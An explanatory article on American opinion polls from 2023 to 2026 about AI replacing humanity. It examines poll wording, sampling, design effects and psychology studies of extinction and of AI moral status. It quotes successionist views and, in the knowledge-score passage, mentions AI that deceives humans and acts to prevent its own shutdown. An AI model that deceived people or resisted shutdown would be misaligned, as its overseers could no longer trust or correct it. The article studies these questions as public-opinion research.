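# What polls from 2023 to 2026 say about AI replacing humanity

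## What the polls ask and how to read them

AI succession means artificial intelligence (AI) systems replacing humanity, either by taking control of the future or by becoming the only minds left in it. Successionism is the view that this would be acceptable or good. Some prominent technologists have expressed similar views, and campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence that the public disagrees. Most of the polls come from the United States and date from 2023 or later. Many concern superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks) and whether anyone should be allowed to build it.

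Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI through trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable and that people should think positively about it. For Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, the evidence is second-hand. Elon Musk testified in April 2026, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, that Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as AI survived. Musk gave this account in a lawsuit against OpenAI, a company whose existence he traces to that quarrel, so he had reason to tell it vividly. But Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) had already attributed similar remarks to Page. Musk has since said something close to it himself. In an October 2026 post reproduced by Torres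 (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Musk described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.)

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) answers those people by calling for a new humanism. Others answer them with polls. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarized one in *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), which describes voters as rejecting an AI race "focused on human replacement". Whether a poll can support such a claim depends on what "replacement" means, what the pollsters asked, and who answered.

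### Two meanings of succession

AI replacing humanity could mean that humans survive but no longer steer the future, or that humans cease to exist while AI minds carry on. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found both ideas in San Francisco. People there use "handover" for a future in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to an AI, and Teslo reports that many who work on AI consider this one of the better outcomes. Teslo had the impression that far fewer people welcome human extinction, though some do. The main example is an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that treats humans as an intermediate step towards machine successors.

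Sutton's argument shows how easily people can confuse losing control with extinction. He argues that no single authority or consensus governs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. If all four claims are true, humans will lose control, but it doesn't follow that they will die out. Yet Sutton has also said, as Jacobin reported, that AI "could displace us from existence", which is a much larger claim.

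A respondent who reads the word "replace" in a questionnaire may have neither meaning in mind, since most people know AI replacement as something that happens to jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Pollsters who ask about AI "replacing people" therefore need to specify what is being replaced, or their results will mix worry about employment with views on humanity's future.

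### Four kinds of question

Pollsters have asked about threat, acceptance, policy and human control. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

A threat question is about what people expect or fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers a poll by the magazine The Argument, which asked 3,008 registered voters how likely it was that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This measures a forecast, so someone who dreads extinction and someone who looks forward to it can both answer "very likely".

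Acceptance questions are about whether it would be all right, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Only these questions bear directly on successionism. They are hard to write well because the answer should depend on details, such as whether the AI minds are conscious and whether humans died out by violence or chose over many generations to have fewer children. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and a respondent could reasonably accept a voluntary succession but reject an imposed one.

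Policy questions concern a law or rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), the questionnaire and results behind the summary quoted above, contains a typical one. Respondents said whether they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. This is a conditional ban, which lasts until stated conditions are met. People can favour it because they fear extinction, distrust the companies, or worry about work. Even a successionist might favour it, to make sure that the successors turn out well. Someone who finds succession abhorrent can oppose the ban because they think superintelligence is remote or expect other countries to build it anyway.

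Control questions concern human primacy, the attitude that humans should keep final authority over AI and that human interests come first. One statement in the same questionnaire was that humanity must remain in control of AI and that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to it. Agreement is some evidence that respondents oppose succession in the first sense, but it is weaker than it looks, because a society that voted to hand its government to an AI would also have chosen how and whether to delegate. The statement also doesn't cover whose interests should come first if those of humans and AI systems conflict, which is the other half of human primacy.

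### Who runs the polls

News organisations commission polls to report on them, as The Economist does with the polling company YouGov (2026). Universities run their own, including Quinnipiac and the University of Pennsylvania, whose Annenberg Public Policy Center produced *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since 2022, the Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, has tracked how much Americans have heard about AI. Groups with a stake in the result also publish polls. The Future of Life Institute published the 2026 poll and an earlier survey of 2,000 adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation several times a year, describes its research as independent. But in its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy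 group, called the results "our polling" while urging lawmakers to act.

Both campaign groups want a particular answer, and they also wrote the questions and chose the alternatives. That doesn't make their numbers false, and readers can check the wording because both groups publish it.

### Samples and weights

A pollster can recruit respondents at random, for instance by drawing home addresses from a national list, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew and Annenberg recruit panels this way and interview them repeatedly. This method is slow and expensive, and Annenberg's summer 2026 survey took more than a month. The alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys online, usually for small rewards. The AI Policy Institute bought the sample for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) from opt-in panels through the supplier Cint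 Exchange and finished the survey in two days.

The polls also differ in whom they represent. Pew and Annenberg describe all adults, while the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll describe likely voters. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 95% of respondents said they had voted in 2024, although roughly a third of eligible Americans did not vote that year. Likely voters matter more to a senator counting votes, but their views may differ from those of the public as a whole.

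Either kind of sample contains too many of some groups and too few of others, and pollsters correct this by weighting. Suppose people without a university degree make up 60% of the population but 40% of the sample. To match the population, the pollster counts each of their answers 1.5 times and each graduate's answer about 0.67 times. The AI Policy Institute weights by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote.

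Weighting can correct a sample only for the characteristics it includes, and leaving out AI use is a problem because opinions of AI vary with it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. People who answer online surveys for rewards may well use AI more than others of the same age and education. If so, an opt-in poll would understate public worry about AI, and a campaign group's results would be biased against its own cause. The bias could also run the other way, and the five weighting variables would not reveal it.

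As a check, the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat a set of its questions with identical wording in 2023, and it reports that the results closely matched. This is reassuring about the institute's handling of its data, but less so about opt-in samples, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in and two volunteer panels can share the same bias.

### The margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth because the pollster interviewed some people rather than everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level,

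margin of error = 1.96 × √( d × p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of respondents, p is the share giving an answer (pollsters use 0.5, which gives the widest margin) and d is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling increase a poll's variance over that of a simple random sample. For weighting alone, a standard approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the example with degrees this comes to about 1.17, so that 1,000 interviews carry as much information as 857 would in a simple random sample. That smaller number is the effective sample size, n divided by d.

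The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 people in June 2026. With d equal to 1, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or about 3.1 percentage points. The institute states 4.2. Dividing 4.2 by the unrounded 3.09 and squaring the result yields a design effect of about 1.85, and an effective sample of about 545. Nearly half of the interviews have, in statistical terms, gone into correcting the mix of respondents. The same arithmetic works for other polls:

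| Poll (2026) | Recruitment and population | Interviews | Margin if simple random | Stated margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Opt-in, likely voters | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.85 (implied) | about 545 |
| Future of Life Institute, February | Web panels, likely voters | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.31 (implied) | about 435 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Random, adults | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.67 (published) | about 790 |
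| Pew Research Center, February | Random, adults | 5,119 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.36 (implied) | about 3,750 |

Annenberg publishes its design effect, so a reader can check the margin of error without working backwards from a rounded figure. More importantly, the formula for the margin assumes random selection. For an opt-in poll, it holds only if the volunteers, once weighted, answer as everyone else would, and the margin doesn't include any error that arises if they don't.

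Small groups within a poll have much wider margins of error than the full sample. The AI Policy Institute's June sample included about 339 Republicans, and with the same design effect, the margin for them alone is about 7 points. On an evenly divided question, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a reported party gap of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance.

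Sampling error hardly matters for a majority of 70 or 80%, though, because no plausible sample of respondents would turn 80% into a minority. The wording of the question can distort the result far more.

### Formats, and opinions made up on the spot

An agree/disagree item asks whether the respondent agrees with a single statement. Some people will agree with nearly anything, out of politeness or haste or because they have no view. This tendency, which survey researchers call acquiescence, inflates support for whatever the pollster asserts. One way to detect it is to give half the sample the opposite statement and check whether agreement falls as much as expected. The AI Policy Institute's three statements on control, all in this format, drew more support than any of its forced choices, but they also covered different subjects, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to acquiescence.

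A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated positions. This largely removes acquiescence, because there is no single statement to agree with, but it lets the pollster choose the opposing position. In the Future of Life Institute's broadest pair, statement A began with the idea that AI should serve people and not replace them, then covered human control, concentrated power, protection of children, privacy and corporate liability. Statement B favoured fast progress, light regulation and letting markets decide. A was chosen by 80% of respondents. The result shows a preference for regulation over a free hand for developers. It doesn't show how many people reject AI replacing humanity, because neither statement supported replacement and a respondent who cared only about privacy had good reason to choose A.

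People often answer poll questions about subjects they have never thought about. Pew found in February 2026 that 48% of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI and another 48% only a little. Someone in the second group who is asked about superintelligence may form an opinion from the wording of the question. The Future of Life Institute's attention checks included questions about fictional politicians and policies, and its pollsters adjusted respondents' weights based on how they did. This helps catch people who will profess a view on anything, but it cannot identify attentive respondents who invent a sincere opinion about a real but unfamiliar subject. Letting people say they are not sure helps more. In Annenberg's spring survey, a third of respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI.

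Annenberg also tested how stable opinions are by interviewing 1,241 people in both spring and summer. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, whereas random answers would have produced a correlation near zero. It was almost as high as the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, a question about their own habits. Americans therefore seem to have real opinions about AI in general, but none of the repeated questions asked about succession or superintelligence, on which most people have had less occasion to form a view. Real opinions can also change quickly. Over the same few months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61%.

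## Polls that ask about AI replacing people or ending humanity

The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll is about as close as any national poll has come to asking about AI succession. Pollsters showed 1,004 likely voters six pairs of opposing statements and asked which one in each pair they agreed with more. Respondents then rated a long list of principles one at a time. Two of the pairs mention AI replacing something, and another is about human control.

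### The paired statements

The last pair of statements was the broadest. Statement A opens with "AI should serve people, not replace them", adds that humans must stay in charge of powerful systems, and then lists other protections, including some for children and privacy. Statement B opens with "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems" and ends with a call to keep "barriers low, liability narrow". Respondents preferred A to B by 80% to 10%, and the other 10% were not sure.

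This pair is unbalanced. Neither statement defends replacement, and even as a question about regulation it favours Statement A, because few voters will choose narrow liability when the alternative protects children. The question order probably added to the bias. Statement A was also the protective one in all five earlier pairs, and someone who had picked A five times had little reason to read the sixth pair closely. The meaning of "replace" is also unclear. Statement A mentions neither jobs nor extinction, so a respondent worried about either could have read that worry into it.

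The pair of statements on control is a better question. Statement A begins "AI must stay under human control". Under it, people would decide what to delegate, understand what a system is doing and be able to stop it when needed. Powerful AI would have "a dependable off-switch", and builders would be honest about what their AI can do. Statement B begins "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter". It adds that mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems, and that safety should come from "strong engineering, real-world monitoring, and fast fixes when problems appear". Among respondents, 77% chose A, 11% chose B and 12% were not sure.

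Both statements in this pair address the same subject and give reasons, so the question is a reasonably fair test of how tightly people want AI supervised, but it doesn't properly test whether they would let AI steer the future. In Statement B, humans still monitor and repair the systems, and the argument for looser supervision is commercial. Neither statement expresses the view that AI would run the world better than people do and should get the chance, and the 11% may simply dislike bureaucracy.

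The remaining pair is about AI replacing human relationships. Statement A begins "AI should not replace the relationships that make life meaningful", meaning family, friends, faith and community, and adds protection for children, safety tests for chatbots and clear labels. In Statement B, AI may become a "tutor, coach, or companion if users want it", because many people benefit from steady support. Respondents preferred A by 73% to 15%. This time Statement B contains a real argument, although the child protection in A again accounts for some of its support. The result has little to do with AI replacing humanity, since humans would still exist if chatbots replaced their relationships.

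### Agreement with single principles

One principle that respondents rated describes the loss of human control fairly well. It rules out AI development that would "severely limit humanity's future options" or "irreversibly" weaken people's power to shape what comes next. In the Future of Life Institute's results, 72% agreed, 7% disagreed and 21% were not sure. The 72% is the best single figure available for public opposition to humans losing control of the future, but "severely" and "irreversibly" make the statement hard to oppose, and a successionist who thinks AI would widen humanity's options could agree with it.

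Another principle bears on whether AI systems could be worthy successors. It states that AI systems should not have legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they would deserve personhood". Among respondents, 70% agreed and 13% disagreed. Because the statement combines two claims, someone who would give rights to a conscious machine but thinks nobody should build one cannot answer accurately.

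More respondents agreed with the plainer statements about control than with the proposed bans. 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control, 85% that humans should be able to override AI systems, and 83% that operators must be able to shut powerful ones down promptly. 76% supported a ban on designing AI to self-replicate, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and 69% supported the conditional ban on superintelligence. 24% were unsure about the superintelligence ban, compared with 13 or 14% for each of the three plainer statements.

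These percentages should be discounted. Agreement ranged from 66 to 85% across 32 principles, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements could have inflated every figure. Strong disagreement also rose through the list, from no more than 4% on each of the first seven principles to mostly 7 to 9% from the fourteenth onwards. For example, 8% strongly disagreed that companies "must not be allowed to exploit children" through AI that creates emotional attachment. Hardly anyone holds that view, so fatigue and careless clicking are likelier explanations, and the attention checks evidently didn't screen them out.

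A poll like this therefore can't measure a small minority. If 3% of voters were convinced successionists, they would be indistinguishable from the 8% or so who had stopped reading. Only slightly more voters disagreed with the principle on personhood (13%) than disagreed, strongly or somewhat, with the one about exploiting children (10%).

### Replacement and extinction as reasons not to build

The institute's earlier survey asked for a different kind of judgement. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them through text messages and a panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes all respondents as randomly selected and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. The true margin is wider, because that figure assumes a simple random sample of 2,000 and doesn't account for weighting.

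Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The examples included new scientific discoveries and planning that can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". The description named companies that intend to build such systems. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. The description ended by noting that the technology is controversial, with supporters citing "enormous benefits" and critics "extreme risks". This is fairly even-handed, but the mentions of outmaneuvering organizations and of progress within weeks may have made some respondents more wary.

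Respondents then rated six benefits as reasons to develop superhuman AI and six risks as reasons not to, from "very good reason" to "very bad reason". The table shows the share who called each a very good or somewhat good reason.

| Reason not to develop | Good reason | Reason to develop | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
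| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates the technology | 65% | Ending disease, aging and death | 58% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | Enabling space exploration and colonization | 56% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% |

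The Future of Life Institute headed its account of these ratings with the claim that respondents cite "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons. Respondents did not raise these risks themselves; the pollsters supplied all six, and respondents rated each one. The top five are also within 2 points of one another, too close for the order to mean much. Loss of control tied with extinction, and concentrated power tied with replacement, so the heading could as easily have featured those. "Replacement" here refers to the replacement of human decision-making, but next to "extinction" it suggests something more like the replacement of humans.

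Still, the extinction rating has an advantage over most questions about AI risk, because respondents had to weigh an outcome and not just predict it. Two-thirds of adults called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, which means they were treating extinction as bad.

Another 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. This group is almost certainly not a sizeable successionist minority, because between 22 and 24% also called each of the other five risks, including concentrated power, a bad reason. Some of these people presumably think the risks are far-fetched. Others may have misread the scale, since a respondent who thinks extinction would be very bad can easily pick "very bad" and so record the opposite of what they meant.

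The results by knowledge fit that suspicion but don't prove it. Bryson Gillette sorted people by how many of 16 questions about current AI capabilities they answered correctly. Among high scorers, 79% considered extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, people earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects alarm about AI.

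Expanding human capabilities and consciousness ranked last among the listed benefits, but 53% still thought it a good reason to go ahead. This suggests that a public that wants to keep humans in charge may not object to humans becoming something rather different. That is the milder of the two possibilities Sutton described when he spoke of succession to AI or to augmented humans.

### The question that pollsters have not asked

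In most polls, replacement refers to jobs. In May 2026, 78% of adults told CBS News (2026) they thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to "replace human workers". The Future of Life Institute also asked about AI replacing relationships, decision-making and "people", without specifying further. None of the questions that use the word "replace" asks about AI minds existing in place of human ones.

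No published national poll seems to have asked whether AI succession would be good, bad or acceptable, even though campaigners and journalists often describe the public as opposed to it. Polling in this field is still new. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute believed its survey was the first large public one on American attitudes to developing superintelligence and similar systems, and it encouraged independent researchers to run more.

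*Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), an independent report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, covers a related subject, the use of AI in science and technology. In its October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that this use will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 59.4% that it will cross boundaries that should not be crossed. But 65.9% also agreed that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", so many respondents must have agreed with both hopeful and uneasy statements. They may have had mixed feelings, or they may have tended to agree with whatever statement they were given. The survey did not ask whether AI should replace humanity.

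### Polls on whether AI threatens humanity

Questions about the threat from AI are much more common. AI Impacts, a research group, lists an early American poll in which 55% were worried about an existential threat and 44% were not. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reported that another 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure.

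News organisations and universities have since asked other versions of the question. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. The firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the university ran with its schools of computing and business, followed two weeks later. The table also includes two other polls from 2026, one by The Argument and one by YouGov.

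| Date | Poll | What respondents considered | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could threaten civilisation | Agree | 61% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI may one day destroy humanity | Yes, in some form | 53% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | A technology will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument (Jain) | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
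| Mid-September 2026 | Politico/Public First | Advanced AI destroys humanity | Moderate risk or higher | 63% |
| 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The figures fall by more than half between 2023 and early summer 2026, then almost triple by the end of September. These swings may not reflect real changes in alarm, because no two rows use the same question.

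The questions ask about different outcomes. Civilisation could collapse and leave survivors, so a threat to civilisation is a lower bar than the destruction of humanity. The degree of likelihood in the question matters at least as much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can truthfully say they are concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but would not call extinction likely. Some questions also add a condition. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the autumn 2025 survey, about two-thirds of respondents put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more if developers build advanced AI without proper safeguards.

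YouGov's March 2026 question helps check the size of these effects. It covered the end of the human race through any technology, including AI, so concern should be at least as high as in a question about AI alone. But 41% were concerned and 45% were not, which puts concern 32 points below Quinnipiac's figure. News events may account for part of the gap. The Express Tribune notes that by September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had all called for slower development of advanced AI. But Politico's poll also came after those calls, and its result was still 10 points lower than Quinnipiac's two weeks later. Different wording is a more plausible cause of that gap than one adult in ten changing their mind in two weeks.

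Results also depend on which answers the pollster or journalist groups together. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, or 37% without the moderate group. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) included the moderate group and described all three as fearful, though a person can rate a risk as moderate without fearing it. In 2023, Business Insider similarly recast the answers to Reuters' question, describing the 61% as believing that AI poses an existential threat to humanity. The Yahoo/YouGov figure could be overstated in the same way. Android Central paraphrased the answer as AI "maybe even one day" destroying us all, and a headline writer could easily drop the "maybe".

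Measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly, as YouGov has done. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll is weak evidence of a wider rise, because the AI Policy Institute had already found in 2023 that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The institute's wording was much closer to Quinnipiac's than Reuters' was.

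### Expecting extinction and accepting succession

Even a perfect measure of how many people expect extinction would reveal little about how many accept succession. Take The Argument's finding that 27% of voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct. Let *a* be the share of those voters who would find it acceptable for AI to take humanity's place, and *b* the share of all other voters who would. The share of the whole electorate that accepts succession is then

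0.27*a* + 0.73*b*

and the poll contains no information about *a* or *b*. If both are zero, nobody accepts succession. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, about 35% do. The pollster would report 27% in either case.

People can also reject the idea of machines succeeding humanity without expecting it to happen. Someone who thinks AI is an overhyped chatbot may find the idea repellent but never worry about it. Such people would appear as unworried in a poll that asks whether AI is a threat, and there could be many of them. Even people who expect extinction may not be very interested in preventing it. Jain reports that only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues.

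Concern is better evidence than expectation of whether people would accept human extinction, because people are seldom concerned about something they would welcome. If everyone who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival would also find extinction unacceptable, at most 27% of Americans could accept it (the 25% who were not concerned and the 2% who gave no answer). The real share is probably far smaller, since an obvious reason to be unconcerned is not believing in the danger.

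But this ceiling applies only to extinction. A person who fears that machines will kill their grandchildren might not mind if humans chose to hand control to AI over several centuries. The survival question doesn't distinguish that person from someone who wants humans in charge forever.

Respondents who worry about AI ending humanity may not be imagining that AI would take its place. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, there might be no AI left running to replace them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worry about models harming people on their own. But about half the public is more concerned about what people might do with AI, and that concern doesn't show how they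 would feel about AI minds succeeding humanity.

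## Academic studies of how people judge extinction and the worth of AI minds

People could reject AI succession because humans would die, because humanity would end, or because they doubt that AI minds are worth anything. Their reason determines which kinds of succession they could accept. Someone who objects only to the killing could accept a peaceful succession, but someone who values humanity for its own sake would reject that too. Someone who thinks machines feel nothing would see little difference between succession and ordinary extinction. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on all of these attitudes, though they weren't studying AI succession.

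### Deaths and the loss of the future

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

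Going from no deaths to 80% of people dying kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%, so the first step is worse if deaths matter most. If the loss of humanity's future matters more, the second step is worse, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild. The researchers described participants who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They put this question to 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, mainly through channels connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. With a preliminary study of 183 Americans, the lay samples add up to 2,485, though the paper's abstract gives 2,507. Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of the outcomes. One version replaced humans with zebras, and in another the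 catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the utopian version, humanity would recover if necessary and go on to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness.

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected. The students and the risk reducers saw only the basic and utopian versions.

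| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The low figures for the basic version don't mean that most people are indifferent to the end of humanity. Suppose harm rises in proportion to the number of deaths. Let *D* be the harm of killing everyone and *L* be whatever else the world loses when humanity ends. The step from no catastrophe to 80% dead then has a badness of 0.8*D*, and the last step has a badness of 0.2*D* + *L*. The last step is greater only if

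*L* > 0.6*D*

With about 8 billion people alive, a participant could think that the end of humanity is as bad as 4 billion deaths, on top of the deaths it involves, and still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad. The threshold is even higher if survivors of the near-extinction would suffer badly. So the basic version identifies people who care about humanity's future much more than most, but it can't separate those who care somewhat from those who don't care at all.

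The sterility version involves no killing, so it is the closest of the versions to a peaceful succession. It doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. When participants ranked the outcomes, 83% of the British and 92% of the Americans ranked no catastrophe best and universal sterility worst. Most therefore thought it worse for humanity to die out than to nearly die out, even when the catastrophe killed nobody. Attachment to humanity isn't the only possible explanation, because involuntary sterility also harms the people it happens to, and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it.

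The utopian version had by far the largest effect. Participants who were told that the long-term future would be wonderful were more likely to call extinction uniquely bad than those who were only reminded to think about the long term, by 27 points in Britain and a similar margin in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care about the quality of the future that extinction would prevent. That seems right, but the two versions also differ in other ways. In the reminder, humanity "could" go on to a long future, whereas in the utopian version it does. The utopian version also adds that if everyone dies, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Some of the 27 points may reflect concern about that loss, which AI successors might prevent.

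None of the versions included a non-human successor. The zebra version changed only which species died, and the happy inhabitants of the utopia were all human. The experiment therefore shows that a good human future makes extinction look worse, but it did not test whether a good AI future would make it look better.

It also leaves out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking, because they skipped the question about differences. They would be the most interesting people here, since anyone who welcomed human extinction would have been among them. In the basic version, the skip excluded 17% of the British participants, 12% of the Americans and 34% of the Oxford students. Some of them may have thought it kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in the ruins, and others probably misread the instructions.

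### What people think is bad about extinction

In a preliminary study for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to call human extinction either "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose "bad". They gave two other American samples and one Chinese sample the options "good", "bad" and "neither good nor bad". In these samples, 66 to 70% answered that extinction within about a century would be bad, 21 to 27% chose neither, and 7 to 9% chose "good". In the newest sample, from March 2024, 17 of 251 people chose "good", which is close to the rate of careless answers in the Future of Life Institute's poll. These studies can't show whether those 17 people believed extinction would be good, felt gloomy or weren't paying attention.

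When Coleman and colleagues asked about the reasons behind the answers, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. AI succession need not raise all of these concerns. Machines that carried on human science and art would preserve much of the progress, and a peaceful succession would spare people the pain. Whether succession would violate the duty to future generations depends on whether AI minds could count as one of those generations.

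Most participants had been picturing a catastrophe with great suffering. They judged a painless extinction less bad, but on average still bad, so something besides the suffering bothers people. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to isolate it in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They asked people to compare, for example, a humanity of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of 1 billion at a time lasting 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, and the researchers held the total number of people and their happiness constant. People preferred the longer-lasting humanity.

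This is the most direct evidence that people value the continuation of humanity apart from the welfare of the humans in it. If they do, happy machines would not be a substitute. However, people may want some civilisation to continue without minding much whether it is human, in which case AI successors could qualify. They may also simply like the idea of a less crowded planet with 1 million people.

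How strongly people feel about extinction depends on what they weigh it against. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at a median of 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before prevention should come first. In a separate experiment, first asking about a risk to a single city roughly halved that threshold but didn't change people's priorities. A large majority can therefore call extinction bad while most people treat it as one problem among several.

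### Concern for sentient AI

How much people value AI successors should depend partly on whether they think such beings matter morally. The longest-running evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group that studies "digital minds". Sentience is the ability to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The institute surveyed American adults first in 2021 and then twice in 2023, 3,500 in total, and again in late 2024.

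By 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. Before the 2021 wave, the institute's researchers registered predictions that underestimated both how much mind people would attribute to AI and how much moral concern they would express. Both rose between 2021 and 2023.

Respondents in 2023 expressed more sympathy for AI minds than those in 2021, but they also found AI more threatening. Growing sympathy therefore doesn't mean that people are becoming more comfortable with powerful AI.

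The newest published results are from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,099 adults whom Ipsos and other commercial panels had recruited to match the census with 1,510 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users had more experience with AI, expressed less moral concern for it and saw it as less of a threat. The demographic differences that the researchers examined, including politics and exposure to AI, explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so weighting by those traits would barely have narrowed it. (Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.)

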